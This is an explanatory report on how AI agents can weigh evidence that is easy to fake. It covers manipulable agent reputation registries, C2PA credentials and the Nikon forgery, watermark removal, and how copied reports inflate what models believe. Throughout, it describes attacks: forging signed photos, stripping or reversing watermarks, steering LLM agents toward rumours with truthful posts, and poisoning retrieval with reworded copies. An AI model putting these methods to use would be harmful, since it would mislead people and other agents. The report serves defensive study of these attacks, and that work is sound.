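The main gap had not closed by the autumn. In April 2026 the Validation Registry was running only on test networks, according to QuickNode's *Contract addresses + ABIs*. Singh reports that by September its developers had withdrawn it for rework and it was still not part of the official release. Any address could still rate any agent, and the standard remained a draft. By about December, ASPERN had counted 911,582 ratings, a third of them from ten addresses. Its count may cover more blockchains than the study's, so comparing the two totals doesn't measure growth.

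Even a working Validation Registry won't show how much a validator has at risk. The drafts leave penalties to whichever outside service does the validating, so an agent will have to look up the stake and the record of enforcement elsewhere.

An agent's record could itself serve as a stake, because an agent with a good name would lose future work if it cheated. ERC-8004 weakens this stake too, because its identities are tokens that owners can sell along with their ratings, as Singh warns. A buyer can then profit from ruining a good record if one fraud earns more than the record cost.

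Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes:

- Hide registrations that have no working agent behind them.
- Give each type of score a fixed unit and range.
- Replace the mean with a median, or with a mean that leaves out extreme values, and cap each reviewer's contribution. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
- Tie each rating to a payment or task that the registry can verify.
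- Make influence cost more as the value at stake rises, either through a deposit that a reviewer loses after a successful dispute or by weighting ratings by payments.
- Group reviewers by their source of funds or by a verified identity, and cap the influence of each group.

*AgentValve* instead limits a group's influence according to how much honest agents trust it. This is much like the flow method for trust graphs and has the same difficulty with newcomers.

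The first four changes look worthwhile even if the others aren't adopted. A fixed range alone would end the single-rating attack on well-reviewed agents. Deposits are harder to get right. If a false rating could gain a forger $0.70 and disputes catch one in ten, the deposit has to exceed $7, and few clients would lock up $7 to review a 70-cent service. For a possible gain of $1,000, the deposit would have to exceed $10,000. Someone would also have to rule on whether a score of 70 was dishonest. Weighting ratings by payments needs no judge, but an owner who pays their own agent gets the money back, minus fees.

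## Provenance credentials for images, video and text

A lab that stakes money on a sprinkler test will probably publish photographs of the wet shoes, but anyone with an image generator can fake them without owning the shoes. A provenance credential can show which camera or program produced a photograph and whether the file has changed since, but not that the test was fair.

The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which has over 300 members. Six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began the work in 2021.

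### Making and checking a credential

Suppose the lab's camera supports the standard. C2PA (2025) describes a credential as a set of statements, a claim that ties them together, and a signature. The camera builds it in four steps:

1. It computes a hash of the image, which changes completely if anyone alters a pixel.
2. It writes the statements. One must describe what happened to the file, such as "created", and another must contain the hash.
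3. It combines the statements into a claim and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which an outside authority vouches for the matching public key. If the camera is online, it can also add a signed time from a timestamp service.

When the lab's designer crops the photo, its hash changes and the camera's credential no longer matches the file. The editing program writes a new credential that records the crop and lists the original photo, with its credential, as an "ingredient". Each later edit adds another credential linked to the previous version, and a collage can have several ingredients. An agent can follow these links back to the camera, which also helps it notice when two pictures come from the same original.

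To check the photo, the agent recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the credential. It then uses the public key to check the signature and confirms that the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list.

### What a valid credential shows

If every check succeeds, the agent knows that the holder of a particular key signed certain statements about the file, and that the protected parts haven't changed since. The signer is often a company or a device, not a person.

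C2PA says that credentials don't establish whether the statements in them are true. The lab's photo could have a valid credential and still show shoes that spent one minute under the sprinkler, or a different model from the one on sale. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer.

Signing software can also sign a fake without detecting it, a problem that *Signing Right Away* (2025) calls "garbage in, gospel out". If an attacker feeds a fake video into a phone in place of the camera's signal, an ordinary signing app will sign it.

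An agent also has to read the statements in a credential, not just check that one exists. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) reports that Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones added credentials only to photos with AI edits, so a credential on a photo from those phones was a reason for more caution.

### The pug that flew a plane

PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes how, in September 2025, the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign a picture it hadn't taken. He photographed a screenshot with a second Z6 III that didn't sign its pictures, then moved the memory card to the one that did. That camera could overlay a new shot on an existing one, and Horshack left the lens cap on so that the new shot was black and added nothing. The camera signed the combined picture as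 its own, and the picture passed the online checking tool of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the C2PA standard.

He then wrote a program that converts any image into Nikon's raw file format, so he no longer had to photograph anything. He used it to get the camera to sign an exact copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane.

Nikon suspended its signing service, but according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), this only stopped new users from installing certificates. Nikon then announced it would revoke all the certificates it had issued, as Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users* reports. That was probably the right decision, though revocation cast doubt on real pictures by photographers who had done nothing wrong.

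Revocation works only if verification tools check for it, and heise's *Photo news* reports that several sites kept accepting the forged images. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) compared two tools on an AI image signed with Horshack's method. Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid and the other reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA's specifications make checking for revocation optional because of privacy concerns.

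### Altered dates and weak signers

Golaszewski and colleagues found several faults in how the standard uses cryptography, but none in the cryptography itself. They could replace the timestamp because the signature doesn't cover it, and checking tools displayed the altered date. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves a photo's location outside the protected part of the file. The researchers inserted a false location, and a checking tool displayed it without any warning.

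Genuine files can also fail verification. A picture from a pilot programme of Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed it. C2PA's remedy for expired certificates is a trusted timestamp, but someone has to add it before the certificate expires.

The trust list also has weaknesses. C2PA's certification programme certifies products and records a security level in each signer's certificate. Golaszewski and colleagues object that certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves, and that no one examines their code. Young and colleagues at Microsoft add that an ordinary offline camera can't provide high-confidence provenance unless secure hardware protects the signing. An agent that accepts every signer on the list is only as safe as the least secure one. A website that accepts every issuer of personhood credentials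 faces a similar risk.

Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Young and colleagues are more hopeful, though Microsoft co-founded the coalition behind C2PA. The standard is still changing. Version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporate some of the critics' suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of the remaining ones.

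### Pointing a camera at a screen

Anyone can get a valid credential for a fake, without exploiting a flaw in the camera, by displaying the fake on a good screen and photographing it with a camera that signs. The credential would even be accurate, because the camera did take that picture at that time. Horshack's first fake used nearly the same method, but he photographed the screenshot with the camera that didn't sign.

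If a phone that signs its photos costs $800 and each picture takes $1 of someone's time, one fake costs $801, but a thousand cost $1,800, or $1.80 each. A forger who already owns the phone pays only for the time. If all the pictures share a certificate, exposing one fake would discredit the other 999, which could raise the forger's costs. But a forger who can feed files straight into signing software may pay almost nothing for each.

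Getting someone else's signature is much harder. To publish a fake under a newspaper's key, a forger has to steal the key or deceive the newspaper, and later fakes are no easier if the newspaper has noticed the first. An agent can therefore treat a valid credential as good evidence that a named newspaper or lab issued a file, but as weaker evidence that the scene in front of the camera was real.

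### What platforms do with credentials

Credentials are easy to remove. A screenshot doesn't preserve them, and most uploads to social media strip them because the platform resizes the file or converts it to another format. According to C2PA's own security guidance, the standard does not protect against complete removal.

In October 2025, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested eight platforms with a video from OpenAI's Sora that carried a credential. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the video might not be real, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

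The publication Indicator ran a larger test that month, posting 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, with 55%.

Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 new files. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. This was partly because the platforms read different marks. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* explains that Pinterest recognised OpenAI's credentials but not Google's, and that several platforms ignored the simpler tag that Meta's generator uses.

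These tests used AI-generated files, which a platform can label while still deleting their credentials. Indicator's figures therefore don't show how many signed photographs would keep their credentials after an upload. The Post's test is more informative on that point, but it used a single video, and platforms may have improved since. TikTok, for example, joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to C2PA (2026).

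C2PA addresses stripping by storing a copy of the credential online and hiding an identifying number in the picture itself. If a platform deletes the credential, a checking tool can use the number to fetch the copy. Young and colleagues consider this combination the most promising approach, although skilled attackers can remove the hidden number too.

### Watermarks on AI output

Some AI companies also use hidden marks to identify what their own generators made. Google's SynthID makes imperceptible changes to the pixels of an image, the frames of a video or the waveform of a recording. According to AI Productivity's *AI Content Labeling Systems Face Their Biggest Test Yet*, the mark should survive compression, cropping and re-encoding.

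A SynthID mark is good evidence that a file is synthetic, but its absence doesn't show that the file is authentic, because a forger can choose a generator that adds no mark. In a sample of files from September 2026, *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) found the mark in images from OpenAI and Runway and in a Google video, but not in images from Meta or Grok.

Forgers want to obtain a camera credential, so its value depends on how hard it is to fake. They usually want to remove an AI watermark, so how hard it is to remove matters more. Free online services already erase Sora's visible logo. Young and colleagues cite methods that remove invisible watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality.

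A forger may add an AI watermark to make real media look synthetic, which Young and colleagues call a "reversal" attack. A shoe company could take a customer's real photo of a split seam, make a trivial change with an AI editor, and circulate the watermarked version. An agent that treats the watermark as proof of fakery would dismiss an honest complaint. Young and colleagues recommend that checking tools show which parts of a picture were edited, which would reveal that the seam was untouched.

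AI assistants don't reliably recognise AI video on their own. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, using Sora videos with the logo removed. Even with the logo, Grok missed 30% and ChatGPT 7.5%, while Gemini caught them all. Gemini also recognised Google's own images in all five of NewsGuard's tests after the testers removed the visible marks. Five tests are very few, but the result suggests that an assistant with access to the right detector has an advantage over one that only looks at the picture.

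### When a credential is missing

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a C2PA credential as "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent". This is fair in 2026 because credentials, like proofs of personhood, are still rare among honest users. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* found credentials in 15 of the 6,845 web images it had sampled by July 2026 (0.22%).

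The likelihood ratio shows how this would change with adoption:

likelihood ratio of a missing credential = (1 − share of genuine photos with one) / (1 − share of fakes with one)

The table assumes that no fakes have credentials and that the agent starts with a 50% chance that the photo is genuine.

| Genuine photos that reach the agent with a credential | Likelihood ratio if it is missing | Chance that the photo is genuine |
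|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 0.998 | 49.9% |
| 30% | 0.7 | 41% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1% |

How much an agent can infer from a missing credential depends on the share of genuine photos that reach it with credentials intact, not on the share of cameras that sign. If 90% of genuine photos start with a credential but platforms strip it from two-thirds of those, only 30% arrive with one, so a missing credential is still weak evidence that a photo is fake.

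Honest people may also leave credentials out on purpose. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, recounts a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A filmmaker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, but her editing software has her name and email address and supports C2PA. If she left the credential out to protect herself, an agent that rejected every file without one would reject her footage.

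The right figure can differ greatly between sources. If a news agency signs every photo on its site, an unsigned photo that appears to come directly from that site deserves suspicion. In October 2026 the UK government was only trialling credentials on some of its content, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, so a missing credential on a government picture gave little reason for suspicion.

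Wider adoption also gives forgers more reason to get credentials, which would make credentials weaker evidence of authenticity, much as bought reviews make star ratings less reliable. If 90% of genuine photos have a credential, and forgers raise the share of fakes with one from 5% to 45% by photographing fake images on a screen with a camera that attaches credentials, the likelihood ratio of a valid credential falls from 18 to 2.

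### Signed text

Most of what an agent reads is text, which is harder to protect because people and programs constantly copy parts of it.

When an agent opens a web page over a secure connection, the site's certificate shows that the page came from that site. But the agent can't pass this proof on to another agent. Both ends of the connection share the same secret keys, so the first agent could have made up the page and a matching record of the exchange.

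HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, lets a server sign a hash of a page's content along with details such as the date. Anyone with the server's public key can then check a saved copy. C2PA offers another way to sign content. According to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, version 2.4 of the standard has separate methods for web pages, structured files such as source code, and plain text.

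The plain-text method hides the credential among the words as a string of invisible characters. It uses 256 of them, one for each possible byte value. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, object that this use of the characters breaks the rules of Unicode, the standard that defines them. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library for the method, C2PA recommends it only where nothing else is feasible.

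None of these methods can verify a sentence copied on its own. Suppose a lab signs a 2,000-word report and an agent copies out "the shoes stayed dry for an hour". The signature covers a hash of the whole report, and nobody can compute that hash from one sentence. If the invisible characters are copied too, the check fails. Agents also paraphrase much of what they read, which leaves nothing to check.

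The agent can avoid this problem by keeping the signed report and pointing to the sentence in it. A second agent can then check the report's signature and read the sentence in context. The lab could instead sign every sentence separately, but then a seller could quote "the shoes stayed dry for an hour" with a valid signature and leave out the next sentence, in which the lab reports that the shoes leaked the following day.

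AI companies can also watermark text through the model's choice of words. Young and colleagues warn that paraphrasing can defeat every such method and that detection works less well on short passages. Even a working text watermark shows only that a model helped with the writing.

### The law in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. The article has applied since 2 August 2026 (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin’ to Me* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed other parts of the Act but left Article 50 largely unchanged. The marking rule had a grace period until 2 December 2026, according to Usercentrics, a compliance software company. Young and colleagues put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue,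 whichever is higher.

The rule applies only as far as marking is technically feasible. Masnick says Anthropic has started watermarking its models' text because of the rule. Masnick also worries that a label saying only "AI was used" will count against people who use AI to write in a second language or to cope with a disability.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day in August, after a later bill postponed it from January (California Legislature, *California AI Transparency Act*). It covers generative AI services with more than a million monthly users. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), these services must put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. Text is exempt, according to the National Law Review. Ten days after the Act took effect,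 Indicator reported that it had found detectors for six of 13 companies and had fooled all but one of those detectors.

From January 2027, California will require large platforms to look for provenance data in the files people post, show it to users and, where technically feasible, keep it. That could end much of the stripping of provenance data. But Young and colleagues warn that platforms may also display older kinds of unsigned metadata that anyone can edit, so an agent will need to find out which kind a label relies on.

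These duties mostly concern synthetic files. The California rule that could help authentic files most takes effect in January 2028. It will require makers of new cameras, phones and recorders for sale in the state to let users add provenance data to what they capture. Because users can decline, a missing credential wouldn't be suspicious even if every manufacturer complied.

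## Telling independent reports from copies

When other writers paraphrase a lab's signed report, their versions rarely include the signature. An agent that finds the same claim about a pair of shoes in five articles has to work out whether five people tested the shoes or only one did, usually without any record of what the writers read.

### Witnesses and juries

Philosophers first asked this question about witnesses. In 2002 Erik Olsson, and separately Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, used probability theory to study when agreement among witnesses, or among repeated readings of one instrument, supports a claim. Agreement is informative only if it would be unlikely if the claim were false. Two witnesses who guess independently will both pick a particular man from a line-up of ten one time in 100. If the second witness copies the first, they will both pick him one time in ten, the same as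 a single witness guessing alone, so the second adds no evidence.

Independence also underlies the jury theorem, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the 18th century. If each juror is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. With 101 jurors who are each right 65% of the time, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

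But real jurors all hear the same evidence, and Franz Dietrich and Christian List showed in 2004 that the theorem's conclusion can then fail. Suppose the evidence points to the truth in 80% of trials and each juror reads it correctly 75% of the time. Each juror is then right 65% of the time (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25). A large jury will nearly always agree on the correct reading of the evidence, but it will be right in only 80% of trials, no matter how many jurors it has, because the evidence is misleading in the other 20%.

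### A report that adds nothing

Bara applies this reasoning to AI agents. Let Θ be what the agent wants to know, such as whether the shoes keep water out, and let R be the reports it already has. A new report Z adds nothing if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The equation means that reading Z would not change what someone who has read R believes about the shoes, whatever Z contains. Bara calls such a report an "epistemic Sybil". It can have a different author, wording and argument from the others, and it can be honest. For example, a faithful translation of an article the agent has already read would be an epistemic Sybil.

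Reports that all come from one source can't together contain more information about the shoes than the source does. But a later report can still add details that the first left out. The first article about a lab test might give only the verdict, while the second mentions that water came in at the toe.

### Why the reports alone can't settle it

Suppose two reviewers say a pair of shoes is waterproof. Each is right 70% of the time, and before reading the reviews, the agent puts the chance that the shoes are waterproof at 50%. One review raises that chance to 70%.

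If the second reviewer copied the first, the two were bound to agree, and the probability stays at 0.700. If they tested the shoes separately, both would say "waterproof" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for a waterproof pair and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for a leaky one. The probability is then

0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845

The agent sees the same two reviews whether they are independent or copied, so a rule that looks only at the reviews must give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in at least one. The best it can do is choose the midpoint, about 0.772, which is off by 0.072 in each case. Bara proves this for any reliability above one half, and choosing the answer at random doesn't help. The limit holds even though the rule has the advantage of being given the reviewers' reliability.

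An agent that knew how often reviewers copy could do better on average. If half of all second reviews were copies, the right figure for two agreeing reviews would be about 0.753. This is closer to 0.700 than to 0.845 because copies always agree, so an agreeing pair is probably copied. But the figure is too low for every independent pair and too high for every copied pair, so a forger who always copies would benefit every time.

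### The effective number of reports

Many reports from a shared source are neither pure copies nor fully independent. Suppose a lab measures how many minutes a pair of shoes stays dry, and its error has variance s² (the average squared error). Several writers then read the result off the lab's chart, each with a separate reading error of variance v². Averaging m articles reduces the reading error but leaves the lab's error untouched, so the variance of the average is

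s² + v²/m

A single article has variance s² + v². Dividing this by the variance of the average gives the effective number of reports, meaning how many articles based on separate lab tests would be as informative as these m:

effective number = m / (1 + r(m − 1)), where r = s² / (s² + v²)

The quantity r is the share of an article's error variance that comes from the lab, and it equals the correlation between the errors of any two articles. Ten articles are worth ten independent ones if r is 0, but only one if r is 1. For any r above 0, the effective number of independent articles cannot exceed 1/r, so at r = 0.5 ten articles are worth 1.8 and a million are worth about 2.

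Survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1960s to allow for respondents who tend to answer alike, such as neighbours. The formula is exact when errors follow a normal distribution, all reports are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated, but few sets of web pages will meet those conditions.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates exact values for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. The table shows how much the second and third reports from one source add when all three agree, with the first counted as 1.

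| Correlation between reports from one source | Second report | Third report | Value of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the formula for averages gives 1.88 instead of 1.70, so it is only a rough guide for yes-or-no reports. Under both methods, the value of extra reports falls quickly, and counting each source once discards some evidence unless the reports are pure copies.

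### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara tested the theory by having a small model in Anthropic's Haiku class read short memos about a fictional company's revenue. Each memo gave one division's sales directly, a second division's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth over the previous quarter. The model had to work out the total. The memos were themselves slightly wrong about the company's true revenue, just as the lab's measurement of the shoes was slightly wrong.

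A program then combined several of the model's answers into a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue in 95% of cases. When the program treated the answers as independent, each added answer narrowed the range but did not make it much more accurate. Across 300 fictional companies, the range contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time with one reading of a memo and 26.3% of the time with 32 readings. A second program accounted for the answers coming from the same memo, and its ranges contained the true revenue between 85% and 94% of the time.

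Bara also varied the number of memos while keeping the number of answers at 16. With one memo, the first program's range contained the true revenue 40% of the time, compared with 86% for the second program's. With 16 separate memos, both ranges contained it 92.7% of the time. The first program therefore failed because the answers shared a memo, not because there were too many answers.

### Errors that agents share

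The second program still fell short of 95%, mainly because the model tended to misread a given memo in the same way each time. Bara estimated the correlation between these misreadings at 0.719, using a separate set of 100 companies. The shared part of the misreadings belongs with the memo's own error, since averaging can't remove either, so r becomes

r = (s² + 0.719v²) / (s² + v²)

With Bara's estimates for the two variances, r rises from 0.33 to 0.81, so repeated readings of one memo can count for at most about 1.2 independent reports, down from about 3. Thirty-two readings come within 1% of the new limit. A program using this correction produced ranges that contained the true revenue 94.0% to 95.3% of the time. Bara decided to try the correction only after the simpler version had failed. The experiment also used one small model on one kind of arithmetic, so other agents may have quite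 different correlations.

Using a different model for each reading should help, but perhaps less than hoped. Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. Answers from two of the best models may therefore be less independent than answers from two mediocre ones.

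A shared mistake can also be harder for the next agent to catch. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) ran more than ten million trials on twelve models and found that a model more readily accepts a wrong answer it was already likely to give. An agent is therefore a poor check on errors passed to it by another agent that runs on the same model.

In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) deliberately induced shared errors by arranging true statements about real news events into social-media posts that hinted at a rumour without stating it. In one case, the posts placed a police officer at the start of an attack and later reported his death. Five separate runs of a model all concluded that he was the first victim, which none of the posts said. Their agreement was not evidence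 for this conclusion, because each run had made the same unsupported inference. Twelve of the 14 models tested accepted more than 65% of such rumours. Acceptance stayed above 50% even after taking a majority vote of five runs or asking another model to review their reports alongside the posts.

### How news spreads

Copying is common even where nobody is trying to deceive. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined a random sample of 200,000 English news articles published between 2017 and 2019. A program linked articles from different outlets if at least 60% of their five-word sequences matched, and it found a near-copy for 18.9% of the articles. The real share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and so left out many matching articles.

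Of 150 linked pairs examined more closely, 52 were the same news-agency story, 40 came from papers with the same owner, and 22 were syndicated columns or broadcasts. Eight reproduced a press release and one republished another outlet's article. The remaining 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages. Removing that text before the comparison eliminated most of the false matches and left the overall share at 18.9%.

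### What three reprints do to a model

Metales and colleagues then tested whether language models count such copies as confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about made-up people, attributed the reports to made-up outlets, and asked four models whether each claim was true. Without a report, the models accepted almost none of the claims. The table shows the percentage they accepted in five of the conditions.

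| Model | One report | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, three outlets, with a note that they share one source | Three outlets, different wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6 | 0 | 71 | 74 | 34 |
| phi4 (14B) | 21 | 62 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 61 | 76 | 0 | 100 |

Three reprints were enough for the two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, to accept most of the claims. A note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference for either model. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted claims from a single report, so its acceptance rate had little room to rise. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, which is reasonable because the reports were their only evidence.

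Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of claims based on one report. When given three reports and a note that they were really one, it accepted none, including the true ones. It seems to have taken the note as a warning, whereas a careful reader would have used it to count sources.

A forger could also discredit three independent complaints about leaking shoes by labeling them as copies of one complaint. When Metales and colleagues added a similar label to the differently worded reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. A note falsely describing the reports as independent didn't significantly raise acceptance in any of the four models.

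More copies didn't always make models more likely to accept a false claim. Llama 3.2 accepted 71% of claims with three copies but only 44% with ten, and phi4 fell from 90% to 50%. Attributing three identical copies to Reuters, AP and BBC News made phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro less likely to accept the claims. This may be because identical text from three rival organisations is a little odd, but the experiment can't confirm that.

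### Repetition against authority

Repetition can also outweigh a source's standing. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models on pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's date of birth. Most models preferred a government agency's version to a newspaper's, and either one to a private individual's or social-media user's.

When Schuster and colleagues showed models the same social-media user's table twice, the models came to prefer it to the government's version. The repetition moved their answers towards the user's table by 30 percentage points on average. Two tables from two different users moved them by 34 points, but a single table with both users' names above it moved them by only 6. The models were responding mostly to repeated text rather than to agreement between users.

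Telling models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't remove it. Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to answer prompts containing a repeated table the way the original model answered them without the repetition. Combined with an instruction about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original preference between sources. They tested it only on multiple-choice questions about tables and don't know whether it would work on ordinary web pages.

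### Can a filter remove the copies?

An agent's developer could instead delete duplicates before the model sees them. This works well for reprints. Metales and colleagues edited articles the way a local paper might, by dropping the agency credit, the opening line and the last 30% of the text. The text-matching program they used linked 92% of these edited articles, but none of 600 rewrites by three language models.

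Rewording the copies also makes some models more likely to give the false answer. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, gave Qwen2.5-72B ten passages for each question, six of which supported the same false answer. The model gave that answer to 4.0% of questions when the six passages were nearly identical and to 22.8% when their wording differed. Even the near-identical copies did damage, since the model answered only 16% of questions correctly and mostly declined to answer or made some other mistake.

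A filter that looked for shared words caught every group of near-identical passages and none of the varied ones. Lee and Kim also tried a filter that compared meanings using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. At one setting, this filter caught 85.8% of the varied groups and wrongly flagged 1.8% of genuine pairs of passages on the same topic. A looser setting caught 98.6% but wrongly flagged 12.1%.

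Such filters measure how similar two texts are, which can have little to do with where they came from. In another of Bara's experiments, a program grouped four reports by how similar their explanations were. Rewriting the explanations in two contrasting styles changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while raising the number of original sources from one to four changed it by only 0.04. At every possible setting, the program either separated at least 85% of the reports that shared a source or merged at least 85% of those that didn't. Bara designed the rewriting as a stress test, so ordinary reports would probably confuse the program less often.

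### Names and numbers

Metales and colleagues had more success with a different clue. A rewrite usually keeps the names and figures of the original, while a reporter who covers the same event separately tends to bring in another witness or another number. Their test therefore calculates

novelty = names, figures and quotations missing from the earlier article / all those in the later article

and treats the later article as a copy if the result is below 0.4. If an article contains ten such items and two of them are new, its novelty is 0.2.

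The test detected 91% of phi4's rewrites and 81% to 90% of those by two other models. It wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs in which two outlets had reported the same event independently. When phi4 added invented names, places and quotations to its rewrites, the test still detected 74% of them.

In a larger trial, Metales and colleagues inserted claims into real news articles and showed a model only the earliest report from each group of detected copies. When the copies were rewritten, this filter reduced the share of false claims phi4 accepted from 67% to 14%. When the rewrites contained invented details, phi4 accepted 34%. The filter also reduced phi4's acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's fell by 10 points, because repetition had also led it to accept true claims.

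However, the test recognised only 17% of articles that journalists had written themselves from the same agency story, interview or press release, since journalists usually add their own details. It also compares items rather than statements, so it can't distinguish "the minister confirmed" from "the minister denied". And it does nothing about two outlets that agree to publish the same lie without copying each other. Phi4 accepted 62% of those lies without the filter and 61% with it.

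### Why experiments on repetition disagree

These results seem hard to reconcile. Repeating a single source influenced all 13 models in Schuster and colleagues' experiment. But three copies from one outlet had no more effect on Llama 3.2 than one report, and repeating a forged institution had almost no effect on Gemini 3 Flash in the search tests by Chen and colleagues.

The choice of models can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.2 3B took part in both of the first two experiments. The type of question probably matters more. Schuster and colleagues measured how far a repeated table changed the probability of each answer when a model had to choose between two equally plausible dates. Metales and colleagues asked for a true or false answer about a claim that nothing contradicted. A small effect from repetition could easily change a close choice but leave a firm "false" unchanged, though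 no experiment has tested this directly.

Models also differ in what they treat as a new source. Llama 3.2 responded to new outlet names, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B to new wording, and Gemini 3 Flash to pages that imitated different kinds of website. A forger can produce all of these with almost no effort, so ignoring plain repetition does not make a model much safer.

Newer models can respond to the real origin of a report if told what it is. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) used scenarios that stated who had observed something and who had merely passed it on. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2.0 percentage points, adding a second speaker who relayed the same observation changed them by 5.7, and giving the second speaker a separate observation changed them by 58.7. A separate observation changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's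 by 42.3. But GPT-6 Sol's choices moved by only 0.7 points in another part of the study, where the scenarios also varied the sources' track records and the quality of the evidence, so even a model that can use this information doesn't always do so.

### What a record of sources can establish

Web pages seldom state their origins so clearly. A lineage record would fill the gap by listing each report's evidence roots, meaning the original observations or documents behind it. A C2PA credential similarly lists the earlier images used to make a picture.

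A reliable record can show that two articles rely on the same lab test. It can also show that an article draws only on reports the agent has already read, in which case the agent can usually ignore the article. Bara points out an exception for text that a language model has processed. A model asked only to paraphrase may also correct the text or add to it from its training, so the article could contain real information that none of its listed sources supplied.

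How much evidence a second article on the same test adds depends on r. The record doesn't include r, so someone has to estimate it separately, as Bara did with the 100 extra companies.

A record also cannot prove that two reports are independent. Two labs with no documents in common may have tested shoes from the same faulty batch, and two reviewers may have read a press release that neither listed. If agents give more weight to reports that look independent, people also have a reason to leave sources out. An admission of copying is therefore usually more believable than a claim of originality, provided it comes from the report's author and not from someone who wants to discredit the report.

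Even an accurate record helps only if the agent uses it. Medical reviewers have long faced this problem because one clinical trial can produce several papers. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide for such reviews, tells them to link those papers while keeping what is useful in each. Krishna, Harit and colleagues found in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) that language models could recognise when papers described the same trial but still gave them too much weight as separate evidence. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Zhou and Wang group the records by source before the model reads them, so that repeated reports from one source don't add entries. Their method needs someone to supply the correct source labels first.

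Some sources can't be public. A journalist may want to show that two accounts came from different people without naming either, and a company may not want to reveal its data. Bara suggests a cryptographic proof that two reports have no listed root in common, similar in spirit to a zero-knowledge proof of personhood. This would protect the sources' identities, but it would work only if the roots were listed honestly and completely.

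## How an agent should discount evidence that is easy to fake

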